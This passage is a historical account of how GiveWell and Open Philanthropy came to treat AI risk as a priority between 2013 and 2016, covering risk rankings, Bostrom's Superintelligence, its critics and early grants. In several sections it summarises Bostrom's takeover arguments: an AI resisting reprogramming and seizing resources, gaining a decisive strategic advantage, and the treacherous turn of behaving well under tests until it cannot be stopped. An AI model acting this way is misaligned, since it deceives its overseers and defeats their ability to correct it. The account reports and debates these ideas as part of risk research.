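He then argued that natural risks are smaller than human-made ones. *Homo sapiens* is several hundred thousand years old. If the species had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving for 300,000 years would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the true background risk is probably lower. New technologies such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology have no such track record, because they are only decades old.

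A 10% risk per 10,000 years is only about 0.1% per century, so even the rate that Berger thought unlikely is small over a human lifetime. The calculation is much less informative about lower rates, because at 1% per 10,000 years the species would have had a 74% chance of lasting this long.

Berger added that anthropic bias can make this kind of reasoning suspect. Only members of a surviving species can make the calculation, so they will always find a long history of survival, even if the risk was high and their ancestors were lucky. He kept the argument because it fitted what GiveWell had found about particular natural risks. The argument is also stronger evidence about extinction than about the lesser disasters in his definition. People have depended on power grids and worldwide trade for only a tiny part of those 300,000 years, and Berger accepted that this dependence could make some natural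 events unusually damaging.

The asteroid figures came from the U.S. National Research Council and NASA. An impact large enough to risk a global catastrophe happens about once in 700,000 years, a chance of one in 7,000 per century. NASA had tracked 93% of the asteroids of that size, and none of them was going to hit Earth in the next few centuries. The untracked 7% leave a risk of about one in 100,000 per century. Impacts like the one thought to have killed the dinosaurs are far rarer, about one in 100 million years, and NASA had found all the asteroids that large. Comets might add about as much risk as the untracked asteroids, and they are harder to detect.

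Berger expected the risk from large volcanic eruptions to be ten to a hundred times that from comets and untracked asteroids. Estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, but he thought that eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures came at most once in 10,000 years, a chance below 1% per century. However, nobody could prevent an eruption, and predictions were poor. He also set aside antibiotic resistance, since humanity had managed without antibiotics until about 1940. One consultant feared that a geomagnetic storm, which can damage power grids, could cause a global blackout lasting years, while other sources expected much less disruption.

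On natural risks, then, GiveWell's own work partly bore out Muehlhauser's complaint. Among the man-made ones, Berger looked for a chance of extreme harm that might plausibly be 1% or more over the next 50 to 100 years, and for a lack of other donors. Nuclear weapons met the first condition but not the second, because philanthropists already spent tens of millions of dollars a year on nuclear security. They spent hundreds of millions on climate change. Berger knew of no other risk on the list that received more than single-digit millions. He put three contenders in order:

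1. **Biosecurity.** Influenza and other natural pandemics were already a credible threat, and engineered pathogens might become a larger one. The American government spent about $5 billion on the field in 2012, but Berger knew of only one American foundation active in it. A donor might influence how the government spent its much larger budget.
2. **Geoengineering research and governance.** Reflecting sunlight away from Earth might offer a cheap, fast response if climate change turned out worse than expected. It might be so cheap that a small country could do it alone and provoke a conflict. Worldwide research funding was only about $10 million a year. Some critics feared that more research would weaken efforts to cut emissions, which Berger thought relatively unlikely.
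3. **AI.** The GiveWell staff were at an earlier stage here and disagreed among themselves. Berger was not confident that AI belonged above the risks he had left out, and he guessed that it would get less money than the other two.

### The disagreement over experts

Berger was generally inclined to defer to "the preponderance of expert opinion". Most academic AI researchers did not seem to regard the rapid development of powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk. They took accidents and AI-enabled crime more seriously, but Berger did not think those could be global catastrophes. He remained interested because he had found no rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified the majority's lack of concern. He thought it could be worth paying for one, even if it concluded that the majority was right.

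Karnofsky added a note to the same post saying that he found AI more promising than Berger did, "to a fairly substantial degree". He agreed that expert opinion was a reason to doubt that there was much useful work to do yet, but thought the stakes were large enough to justify some work even if it had a relatively low probability of helping. He wanted well-resourced, full-time efforts with substantial input from mainstream computer scientists, and as far as he could tell, none existed.

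Berger and Karnofsky had the same interviews but interpreted the experts' silence differently. Berger treated it as the default evidence about the size of the risk. Karnofsky wanted to know whether it came from justified confidence or from inattention. He guessed inattention, and hoped to make AI a priority if he was right. Dietterich had given Berger a reason to be wary of deferring to AI researchers by comparing them to the developers of jet propulsion, who may not have been well placed to judge whether people would use it to build bombers.

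Karnofsky's position had changed a lot since 2012, but his standards for evidence had changed less. He still did not rely on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, and he had not endorsed MIRI.

### What came from FHI

In September 2013, Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, had told Berger and a colleague that AI posed a larger existential risk than the other catastrophes did. He argued that most of those, such as nuclear war, would probably leave survivors. A nuclear winter would become less deadly with time and allow them to recover, whereas a dangerous AI would become more capable. GiveWell's notes also record his view that no major philanthropist was giving in this area out of concern for future generations, and that many people might follow a GiveWell recommendation.

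Berger still put AI third, so Shulman did not determine the order. He may have had more effect on how GiveWell thought about future generations. He explained that the value of preventing extinction depends on how long civilisation would otherwise last. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, had assumed an extinction risk of one in 1,000 every year, which gives civilisation an average of about 1,000 more years. Shulman thought the risk would probably fall as people spread into space and ran out of new technologies to discover. He expected civilisation to exist in a million years, which makes preventing its end far more valuable. Berger made a similar point, writing that the harm from even very unlikely catastrophes might be high, depending on the moral weight one gives to future people. He named Shulman as one of two people with whom GiveWell had published a broad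 conversation about these risks. The other was Seth Baum, who ran a separate research institute in the field, but GiveWell (2013) noted Bostrom's definition of existential risk in that conversation too.

It is hard to say how much of Shulman's advice should count as FHI's. In the *Flow Through Effects Conversation*, a recorded discussion about the indirect, long-run results of doing good, he introduced himself as a research fellow at MIRI, while Beckstead took part for FHI. Karnofsky later recommended the recording to readers interested in his views on the far future, which shows its connection to the weight he gave future generations. In a written exchange with Beckstead, Karnofsky agreed with a point about the far future but found it harder to see how it led to existential risk.

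In *A Long-run perspective on strategic cause selection and philanthropy*, Beckstead and Shulman (2013) wrote that a philanthropist who wished to remain anonymous had asked what they would do with unlimited money. They replied that they would begin by systematically examining a wide range of options. GiveWell Labs was already doing much the same, so the essay is better evidence of a shared approach than of influence.

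Beckstead's interview with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in April 2014 had no visible effect on the choice of risks or the weight given to future people. They mostly discussed what FHI and its sister centre at Cambridge would do with more money. But Ó hÉigeartaigh also told Beckstead that FHI's researchers had raised awareness of AI risk in academia and industry, which had led to Russell's active involvement. He was describing his own institute's achievements in a conversation about funding, so the claim calls for some caution. If he was right, FHI had helped to persuade the most worried of the three professors GiveWell consulted. Russell also referred to Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and suggested that GiveWell talk to him.

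By June, GiveWell had commissioned Beckstead, whom Berger described as a former GiveWell employee, to study disaster shelters, which might help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe. Beckstead did this contract work while at FHI. It added shelters to the list of candidates, but they did not make Berger's top three.

The funder's published conversation with Bostrom took place almost a year after the ranking, too late to have shaped it. By then Beckstead had joined the funder's staff, and he asked the questions. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), Bostrom advises donors to choose capable people rather than promising projects. He also recommends funding work on problems that would arise only with human-level or more powerful AI, because others will probably fund research on nearer problems anyway.

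After joining Open Philanthropy, Beckstead used FHI's material to ask whether faster progress in AI would be good or bad. In a post for the funder, he started from a survey of people at FHI's 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would remove whatever risk remained from those other sources. Getting it a year sooner would then avoid about 0.16 points of other risk. Speeding up AI would cancel that gain only if it raised the risk from AI itself by more than 3%, from 5 points to about 5.16. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey, and guessed that the people who answered it were unusually worried. The result did not support the view, common among those people, that speeding up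 AI was dangerous.

### How much future generations should count

GiveWell had said little in public about how much it valued the far future. Karnofsky conceded this in early 2014, in an email discussion later published in edited form (Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser 2014). He wrote that this was because his beliefs were difficult to convey, not because of public relations.

A week after Berger's ranking, Karnofsky (2014) gave a fuller answer in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*. He broadly accepted that most of the good a donor does may come from effects on future generations. Without that belief, he wrote, he would probably have favoured aid to the poor in developing countries and been far more interested in animal welfare. He reasoned from the past few centuries, in which people who contributed to growth had helped later generations enormously, and he expected this to continue.

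He gave only limited weight to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. He saw no obvious flaw in its analysis, but it relied on specific predictions about the distant future that were supported by little except speculation. He had defended the same attitude to large, shaky estimates with his formula in 2011.

Karnofsky argued that even a donor who fully accepted Bostrom's conclusion need not concentrate on preventing catastrophes. Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "existential risk," which Karnofsky had taken to be an event that kills everybody more or less immediately. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, he learned in January that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser meant anything that leaves humanity drastically short of its potential. On their definition, a permanent end to economic progress could be an existential catastrophe, so almost anything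 that made people more capable might count as reducing the risk.

Karnofsky's other arguments were practical. The developments that had most improved the long-run future, such as the steam engine, seemed to him to have come from people pursuing tangible goals, and he knew of few great successes by people acting on speculative arguments about the future. Tangible work also produces feedback, so people who do it learn faster. The historical comparison somewhat undervalues prevention, since averted catastrophes leave little for historians to find. Karnofsky made an exception for people who knew enough to judge unusual, high-risk projects, and thought GiveWell was getting better at judging them.

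The post therefore supported work on catastrophic risks in general without favouring AI. Karnofsky called the area promising because few donors worked in it and philanthropists can wait a long time for results, and he also gave some weight to the far future. But he thought scientific research, public policy or help for the poor might turn out to be better causes.

Karnofsky's next update, on 30 October, left the order unchanged. Biosecurity and geoengineering were the top contenders, and AI was one of several potential contenders that the staff were still investigating. Howie Lempel was taking over the work on catastrophic risks, while Berger now concentrated on American policy. The staff paused the AI investigation when they heard of an upcoming conference on the subject, though they kept up with major new work, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

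## How Superintelligence and its reception changed the funder's view, 2014–2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, soon after Berger had ranked AI third among the catastrophic risks that GiveWell might fund. Karnofsky skimmed it before its release. He thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years without much success, only clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Its reception was much better than he expected, which led him to drop his main reason for doubting the case for AI risk.

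### The argument of the book

Bostrom began with speed. He called the transition from a machine about as capable as a person to one far more capable the takeoff, and described its pace with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people do the design work, the effort grows slowly. Once the machine does most of it, the effort grows with the machine's intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If it falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it rises in step with intelligence, it cancels out the growing effort, and intelligence increases only linearly. Bostrom admitted it was unclear how hard it would be to improve the software of such a machine, but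 he still thought a fast takeoff was more likely than one lasting decades.

The speed of a takeoff affects competition between projects. If the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader has a superintelligent machine before the rival's takeoff has started. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, the rival has time to copy whatever works. Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. The machine could gain one without an army, through persuasion, hacking, planning and new technology.

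The result then depends on the machine's goals. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. He also argued that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, which he called instrumental convergence. A machine will calculate more digits of pi, or cure more diseases, if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, becomes more capable and acquires more resources.

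Together these claims imply that a machine could cause a disaster by pursuing a badly chosen objective. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. It turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. Tests might not reveal the problem in time, because a machine with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom called the change in behavior at that point the treacherous turn.

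A scenario that requires several specific things to happen is less likely than any one of them. Karnofsky made this point in March 2015 in a comment under GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update*, when a reader asked what the staff meant by the label "somewhat conjunctive". For example, five independent steps have a joint probability of about 33% if each has a probability of 80%, and about 3% if each has a probability of 50%. But Bostrom's steps are not independent, and the danger does not depend on all of them. A machine with a bad objective might also do enormous harm after a slow takeoff, if people had by then handed it many decisions.

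### What Open Philanthropy accepted

Open Philanthropy published its own assessment in August 2015, in the shallow investigation it had begun the year before. It recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI, but did not endorse all of it.

The staff came closest to Bostrom's view on the danger of a badly chosen objective. They thought that an advanced agent with a seemingly harmless goal could seek vast physical resources, including ones that people need to survive. They stressed that the agent would be pursuing exactly the flawed goal its makers had given it, not misunderstanding them. They also accepted that machines could harm people without malice, by competing for resources, as people have harmed other species. They did not name the orthogonality thesis, but noted that machine learning had made much more progress on acquiring knowledge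 than on acquiring appropriate goals.

The staff were more cautious about the speed of the transition, which they called highly uncertain. Chess programs took decades to advance from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everybody, which suggests that a machine might pass through the human range slowly. But human intelligence evolved from that of earlier hominids in a relatively short time. The staff inferred that the difference might be small on some absolute scale, even though it had transformed the planet. A system that learned from experience and ran much faster than a brain might also change too quickly for people to manage it by trial and error.

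They had similar doubts about a takeover. More intelligence might bring limited benefits, though they thought this unlikely. A system might also find a way to set its own reward to the maximum, and then have no need to do anything in the outside world. Narrower systems, such as one that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might change the world before any general agent existed. Karnofsky had earlier suggested that tools might come before agents, and this remained one of their uncertainties.

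The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" appears only in a footnote, in a quotation from Bostrom. The main text leaves out the treacherous turn, a significant omission because it is Bostrom's reason for thinking that careful testing might fail. Open Philanthropy relied on the milder argument that engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because it does a limited job under known conditions, but nobody knew how to do the same for a capable agent acting in a wide variety of circumstances.

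The staff added a danger the book had not emphasised, the use of AI for war and social control. Amodei, by then one of the funder's scientific advisers, suggested that AI's effects on military strategy might be among the most serious and least studied risks. Neither MIRI nor FHI had concentrated on these risks, but Open Philanthropy thought misuse might matter as much as loss of control.

The funder therefore found Bostrom's scenario plausible enough, and the stakes large enough, to favour preparing for it, but did not adopt it as a forecast. Favouring preparation required less confidence than believing the book, but more than the tiny probabilities that Karnofsky had refused to rely on in 2011.

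### Why the reception counted for more than the book

Karnofsky already knew the argument in *Superintelligence*, but he changed his mind when other people responded well to it. Ever since he first heard the case in 2007, his main doubt had been that relevant experts did not support it, which he took as a sign that strong counterarguments probably existed. He could learn whether they did from the researchers' reactions to the book, but not from reading it himself.

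Karnofsky later called the reception of *Superintelligence* the "most dramatic update" on this question. The book drew a lot of favourable attention, some of it from public figures. Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make an argument like his own distinction between tools and agents. In his Open Philanthropy retrospective, he recalled that friends in the field had also given him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

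Bayes's rule shows how such observations can change a belief. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative, since Karnofsky published none. Suppose he was choosing between two explanations of the researchers' silence:

- hidden objections: they had strong counterarguments but had not bothered to publish them
- inattention: most of them had never thought seriously about the subject

In June 2014 he had guessed that it was inattention, so give that 60% and hidden objections 40%. Suppose next that a reception as good as the one the book received had a 25% chance if the researchers had been inattentive, and a 5% chance if they had hidden objections. The overall chance of such a reception was then

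0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17

and the probability of hidden objections after seeing it is 0.02 ÷ 0.17, or about 12%.

On these numbers, Karnofsky could be very surprised by the good reception even though it supported what he already suspected. With only a 17% chance of a good reception, he would have confidently predicted a bad one, because researchers who had ignored the subject for years would probably ignore a book about it too. The good reception was unlikely under both explanations, but it was evidence for inattention because it was five times as likely under that explanation as under the other.

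The 12% is the probability that researchers had hidden objections. The probability that Bostrom was wrong could be much higher, since the subject might not matter even if researchers had overlooked it.

One of Karnofsky's weaker observations was the praise from public figures, which showed little about what AI researchers thought. By December 2014, comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, together with the book, had the media "buzzing" with talk of an existential threat, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Neither man was an AI researcher. In January, nearly 200 intellectuals wrote essays on thinking machines for the website Edge.org, in answer to a question that mentioned Bostrom's "superintelligence", as MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* recounts. This attention shows that the subject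 had become respectable to discuss, which is useful to know if researchers had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish.

Russell's support was better evidence, but he had already told GiveWell in February 2014, months before the book came out, that the risks needed immediate attention. Afterwards, he began arguing for this in public.

The reports from friends were the most direct evidence, because people can't have a strong reply ready to an argument they have never heard. But these reports were second-hand, and the colleagues might have thought of a good reply later. The observations also overlapped, since much of Karnofsky's information came through the same circle of friends and advisers. If he had treated three of them as independent, each five times as likely under inattention as under hidden objections, the probability of hidden objections would have fallen from 40% to about 0.5%, which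 would be far too confident.

Karnofsky ranked his new view of the experts as the most important reason he changed his mind, but he had others. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large networks on examples, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. These methods might make an agent easier to build than a tool, and might make it very hard for people to see how either reached its decisions. MIRI had also improved its operations.

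### The critics on Edge.org

Karnofsky's argument depended on the published criticism being a fair sample of the critics' arguments. Open Philanthropy described a November 2014 discussion on Edge.org as broadly representative of the case against worrying about AI. It found most of the arguments there unconvincing and invited readers to judge for themselves.

The debate started with *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who was reacting to news reports about Musk and Hawking. He argued that people had turned a useful set of techniques into something like a religion. His main example was automatic translation, which depends on examples from millions of human translators who aren't paid for them. In his view, the myth of an independent machine intelligence hides their contribution.

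He also argued that if somebody invents a cheap 3-D-printed assassination drone, it makes little difference whether teenagers or an AI system send it out to kill. In his view, the danger is in the drone, so society needs ways to control drones. This is a reasonable point about weapons, and it fits the funder's own concern with misuse. But it does not answer Bostrom, because the machine he describes might invent weapons that nobody had thought to control. MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser compared the argument to saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands rather than their intelligence.

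The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that stories about AI disasters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that evolution had made some men want to dominate others, but a machine need not have that desire. In MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), Muehlhauser pointed out that this amounts to accepting the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's machine would seek power because power is useful for its goal, whatever that goal is, rather than from a desire to dominate.

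Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, could not see what an AI would gain by preventing people from reprogramming it. Muehlhauser answered with instrumental convergence. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to resist being reprogrammed. Kelly's better argument, in The Technium's *Why I Don’t Worry About a Super AI*, was that AI was improving steadily rather than exponentially, which left people decades to correct the machines' mistakes. Muehlhauser agreed that progress was not generally exponential. Kelly's argument remains serious if the takeoff is slow, and Open Philanthropy itself called the speed of takeoff highly uncertain.

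Russell replied to the critics that the concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. A decision's quality here means how well its results score on an objective people have specified. If the objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values.

For example, suppose a factory controller can set a pollution filter to any value *s* from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The filter slows production, so output is 100 − 40*s*. A controller told to maximise output sets *s* to 0 and produces 100 units. If people also value clean air at 60*s*, their total benefit is 100 + 20*s*, which would be 120 with the filter fully on but is only 100 at the controller's setting. The controller followed its instructions correctly, and a more capable one would only find the same wrong setting faster.

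Russell thought that AI researchers should respond by changing their field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He saw no case for regulating basic research. The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted much of this reply on its website as a description of its own position, which let it present its argument in the words of a leading AI researcher.

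The reply answers Pinker well. It does not establish a fast takeoff or a decisive strategic advantage, but Russell did not need either claim to say that the problem deserved research.

### What weak criticism can show

The Edge discussion was a poor place to look for AI researchers' best objections to *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser suspected that some of the participants had not had time to read the book. John Brockman, the site's editor, had asked for comments of up to 500 words on Lanier's essay, though he allowed other subjects. Of the 18 listed respondents, only Russell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were prominent AI researchers, and Russell agreed with Bostrom.

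Brooks did have the relevant expertise. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), a post republished by Robohub, he argued that recent advances had brought machines hardly any closer to having intentions. Deep learning could teach a machine to recognise images of cats without teaching it what a cat is. The Roomba, a cleaning robot from his former company, treated a person like any other obstacle and had no concept of a house. He thought a machine capable of deliberate evil was probably centuries away, and that worrying about one was an immense waste of time.

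The title suggests the argument that Karnofsky had expected from AI researchers, that people would choose to build tools because tools are safer. Brooks instead argued that people did not know how to build anything else. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised Brooks's account of existing technology, but complained that people in the wider debate were reacting to their associations with the word "AI" instead of examining Bostrom's claims.

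Russell answered Brooks's estimate of "centuries" with a story from nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show how often they are, and it is famous partly because Szilard's idea came so soon after Rutherford's dismissal.

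Even if the published criticism was weak, researchers might have had stronger objections that they had not published. In the illustrative calculation, suppose that weak public criticism was 90% likely if researchers had been inattentive and 60% likely if they had strong hidden objections. The probability of hidden objections then falls only from 40% to about 31%. Weak criticism is only weak evidence against hidden objections because Karnofsky's original hypothesis was that experts with good arguments would not bother to publish them, and that hypothesis more or less predicts bad arguments from other people.

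Besides reading the published criticism, Open Philanthropy's staff had asked senior computer scientists for their views. A failure to find good objections means more after such a search, because critics don't have to start the argument themselves.

The search did turn up one reasonable objection, that it might be too early to work on AI risk. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) collected answers to many critics and labelled several of their errors "malevolence confusion" or "consciousness confusion". But it also listed timelines as a point of dispute with the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Jeff Hawkins and Yann LeCun. Mitchell had told GiveWell something similar. Unlike those confusions, the belief that AI is far off could be a reason to spend money on something else.

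In response to this objection, Open Philanthropy acknowledged a substantial risk that later researchers, who would understand the danger better, would do the most important work regardless of what anyone did in 2015. But it replied that some risks might arrive sooner, and that a mature research field takes years to build. Both points are sensible, but they depend on judgements about timing that the book's reception could not settle.

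Objections to particular steps in the book's argument took longer to appear. Bostrom distinguished machines that think faster, think better or work together in large numbers, and claimed that any of the three could in time develop the other two. Wilks (2019) saw no reason to expect faster thinking to lead to better thinking, since large gains in processing speed had not by themselves improved AI. A defender of Bostrom could answer that a fast enough machine would do centuries of research in a year and might discover how to build a better one. The objection does address something Bostrom wrote, but it appeared too late for Karnofsky to consider in 2014.

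### The conference in Puerto Rico

A better test came in January 2015, at the conference Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation to wait for. The Future of Life Institute, then a new volunteer-run group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy.

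The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gave Bostrom's ideas an important place, but it also included sessions on jobs, the law on autonomous systems, and how and when anyone might create human-level AI. A three-hour session on the afternoon of 4 January was about whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and the panellists included Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI company DeepMind. All three professors Berger had interviewed the year before took part in the conference.

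Researchers with strong objections could therefore put them to Bostrom and Yudkowsky in person. Karnofsky was not there, but the reports he received helped convince him that he had been wrong to guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments.

The conference was also a limited test, partly because researchers who dismissed the subject had little reason to travel to Puerto Rico. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing each other's remarks without permission, which probably made the discussion more candid but leaves outsiders unable to check how good the objections were. Tallinn, who had supported MIRI for years, helped fund the event. Several of Bostrom's FHI colleagues attended, and the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed work as an organiser and author of the technical agenda.

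### An ambiguous letter

An open letter followed the conference. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, including Russell, Dietterich, Bostrom and DeepMind's three founders, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), FHI's sister centre at Cambridge. A week later the letter had more than 4,000 signatures, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

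*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich et al., 2015) was an easy letter to sign. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", said that there were concrete directions to pursue, and mentioned economics, law, computer security and other fields. Someone who cared only about self-driving cars could agree with all of this. A longer document linked to the letter did include superintelligence, but as one subject among many.

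Open Philanthropy recognised the problem but argued that the letter was a reason for concern either way. If the signatories thought that losing control of advanced AI deserved research, their expertise supported the cause. If they did not think so, signing without a public disclaimer showed that they had not engaged with the question. In that case, the people best placed to examine a serious risk were not doing so, which was another reason to prepare for it.

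This argument leaves out a third kind of signatory, who had thought about loss of control and doubted it but supported the rest of the letter. Dietterich, who had doubted runaway self-improvement in his GiveWell interview but favoured safety research, may have been one. A lack of engagement also shows only that nobody has checked whether the risk is real, which can make an investigation more valuable but doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

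Karnofsky did not treat the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions that did not fit any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He resolved to give less weight to a lack of endorsements from recognised experts, and more weight to arguments that were getting attention in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good.

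This helps explain how FHI's standing with the funder rose. In 2012 the absence of outside experts had counted against the people warning about AI, but by early 2015 it made them the nearest thing to experts. The new policy is risky, since a community can study a question closely and still be wrong. Also, if AI researchers are not experts on AI risk, their approval of *Superintelligence* is no better a guide to the danger than their silence had been. It can only correct Karnofsky's mistaken guess about what they knew.

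### Musk's money and the March ranking

On 15 January Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He cited the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Most of the money was to go to technical AI research, and the rest to fields such as law, ethics and economics, according to CSER (2015).

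This was good news for the field, but it complicated Open Philanthropy's own plans because the funder looked for causes that other donors neglected. Karnofsky worried that whatever had convinced him had convinced others too, and that the cause might stop being a good opportunity just as he came to see the case for it. The institute's first competition was to distribute about $6 million of the gift at $2 million a year, roughly what FHI and MIRI together spent annually on all their work.

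In its March 2015 update on catastrophic risks, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and described AI as highly important and worth investing in. Biosecurity remained the top priority, and AI ranked second alongside geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and work that might reduce several risks at once.

This order reflected the staff's priorities for the next few months as well as the danger of each risk. The staff considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on the list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". Their highest priority was to hire a full-time specialist, and biosecurity suited one better because it was a large and complicated field. The AI field had few researchers to fund, and the staff were unsure what opportunities remained after Musk's gift. They planned to stay in close contact with the Future of Life Institute and see what it left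 unfunded.

Open Philanthropy had also changed how it chose causes. Instead of committing a lot of money to one or two causes in advance, it would keep a longer list and look for unusually good people or grants in those causes. AI could therefore receive money without first ranking above biosecurity. Within six months, Open Philanthropy hoped to be in the late stages of at least one "big bet", meaning a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more.

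### The grant to the Future of Life Institute

Open Philanthropy found the funding gap it was looking for in the institute's competition. Nearly 300 applicants asked for about $100 million in total, more than sixteen times what was available. Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that the institute would have to reject a number of promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. In late June, its representatives attended the meeting where the review panel made the final choices, and concentrated on the proposals that an extra donation would affect.

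Open Philanthropy granted $1,186,000, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). That was enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest, and the competition supported 37 projects. Open Philanthropy thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded the additional projects without the grant, because Musk had capped his contribution at $6 million.

The institute also had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years. If a competition spent part of its $2 million for the first year on one-year projects, some of the money for the second and third years would be left without projects to fund. The extra grant let the institute fund short projects without this problem, and the funder also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

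Open Philanthropy cared about the competition as well as the individual projects. The competition was the first formal call for proposals in AI safety, and its grants were the first meant to pay for mainstream academic work in the field. If good researchers applied and got nothing, they might lose interest in the subject. The funder was confident enough in the benefit of supporting the competition to accept that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere.

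The staff also saw a serious risk that none of the research would prove useful. They had smaller complaints about the competition. The institute had led them to expect more very strong first-round proposals than they found. It had also told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made a long application less worthwhile, and some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals. This may partly explain why the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, one of the methods that had changed Karnofsky's mind.

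FHI had ties to the competition's organizers, its applicants and Open Philanthropy. Daniel Dewey, an FHI research fellow, was closely involved in running the competition and was among Open Philanthropy's main contacts. He was also a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the funder's decisions and was still a research associate at FHI. Five applicants were current or former FHI employees or research associates. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. The disclosures show how few people there were in the field for a funder to consult, hire and support, but they do not show that anyone treated FHI's proposals unfairly.

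FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the programme. On 1 July the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced £1 million for FHI and its sister centre at Cambridge to study technical and policy questions about machine intelligence. This was apparently the same award as the $1.5 million for a joint research centre reported in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, because the two amounts were about equal at the exchange rate of the time. FHI's researchers probably received money for separate projects too, since their total was larger than this award.

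Musk and Open Philanthropy both funded the joint centre, according to the university. Neither the university nor Open Philanthropy published how much each funder contributed. Open Philanthropy's grant made up about a sixth of the combined $7.2 million, so its share of the centre would be around $250,000 if the institute divided the costs in proportion. The actual share could have been anywhere from a token amount to most of the award, depending on whether the centre would have been funded with Musk's money alone.

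## The 2016 decision to make AI risk a major priority

After funding the Future of Life Institute's competition, Open Philanthropy's staff still had to decide how much more to do about AI. In a September 2015 GiveWell update, Karnofsky admitted that they had spent too long on that grant and too little on their search for a biosecurity specialist. Six months earlier, the staff had thought the field of AI risk was too small to occupy a full-time specialist, but interest was now growing so fast that it might need one. They hired Daniel Dewey, the FHI research fellow who had helped run the competition, to study the field as a contractor who might later join the staff.

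In May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority that year. Karnofsky called this a larger bet than the funder was making on any other focus area, mainly in terms of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He did not know whether the staff would find any very large grants in 2016. He normally preferred causes with plenty of "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate quickly, and AI had few. He expected the benefits to come in later years, once the staff knew the field and its researchers well, and he planned to review the decision after about a year.

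He made the case in two posts. The first, on 6 May, covered what AI might do and how soon, and the second covered why a philanthropist should act on it.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or greater. Since people could disagree about what is comparable, he added a second definition that he thought would probably satisfy the first. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

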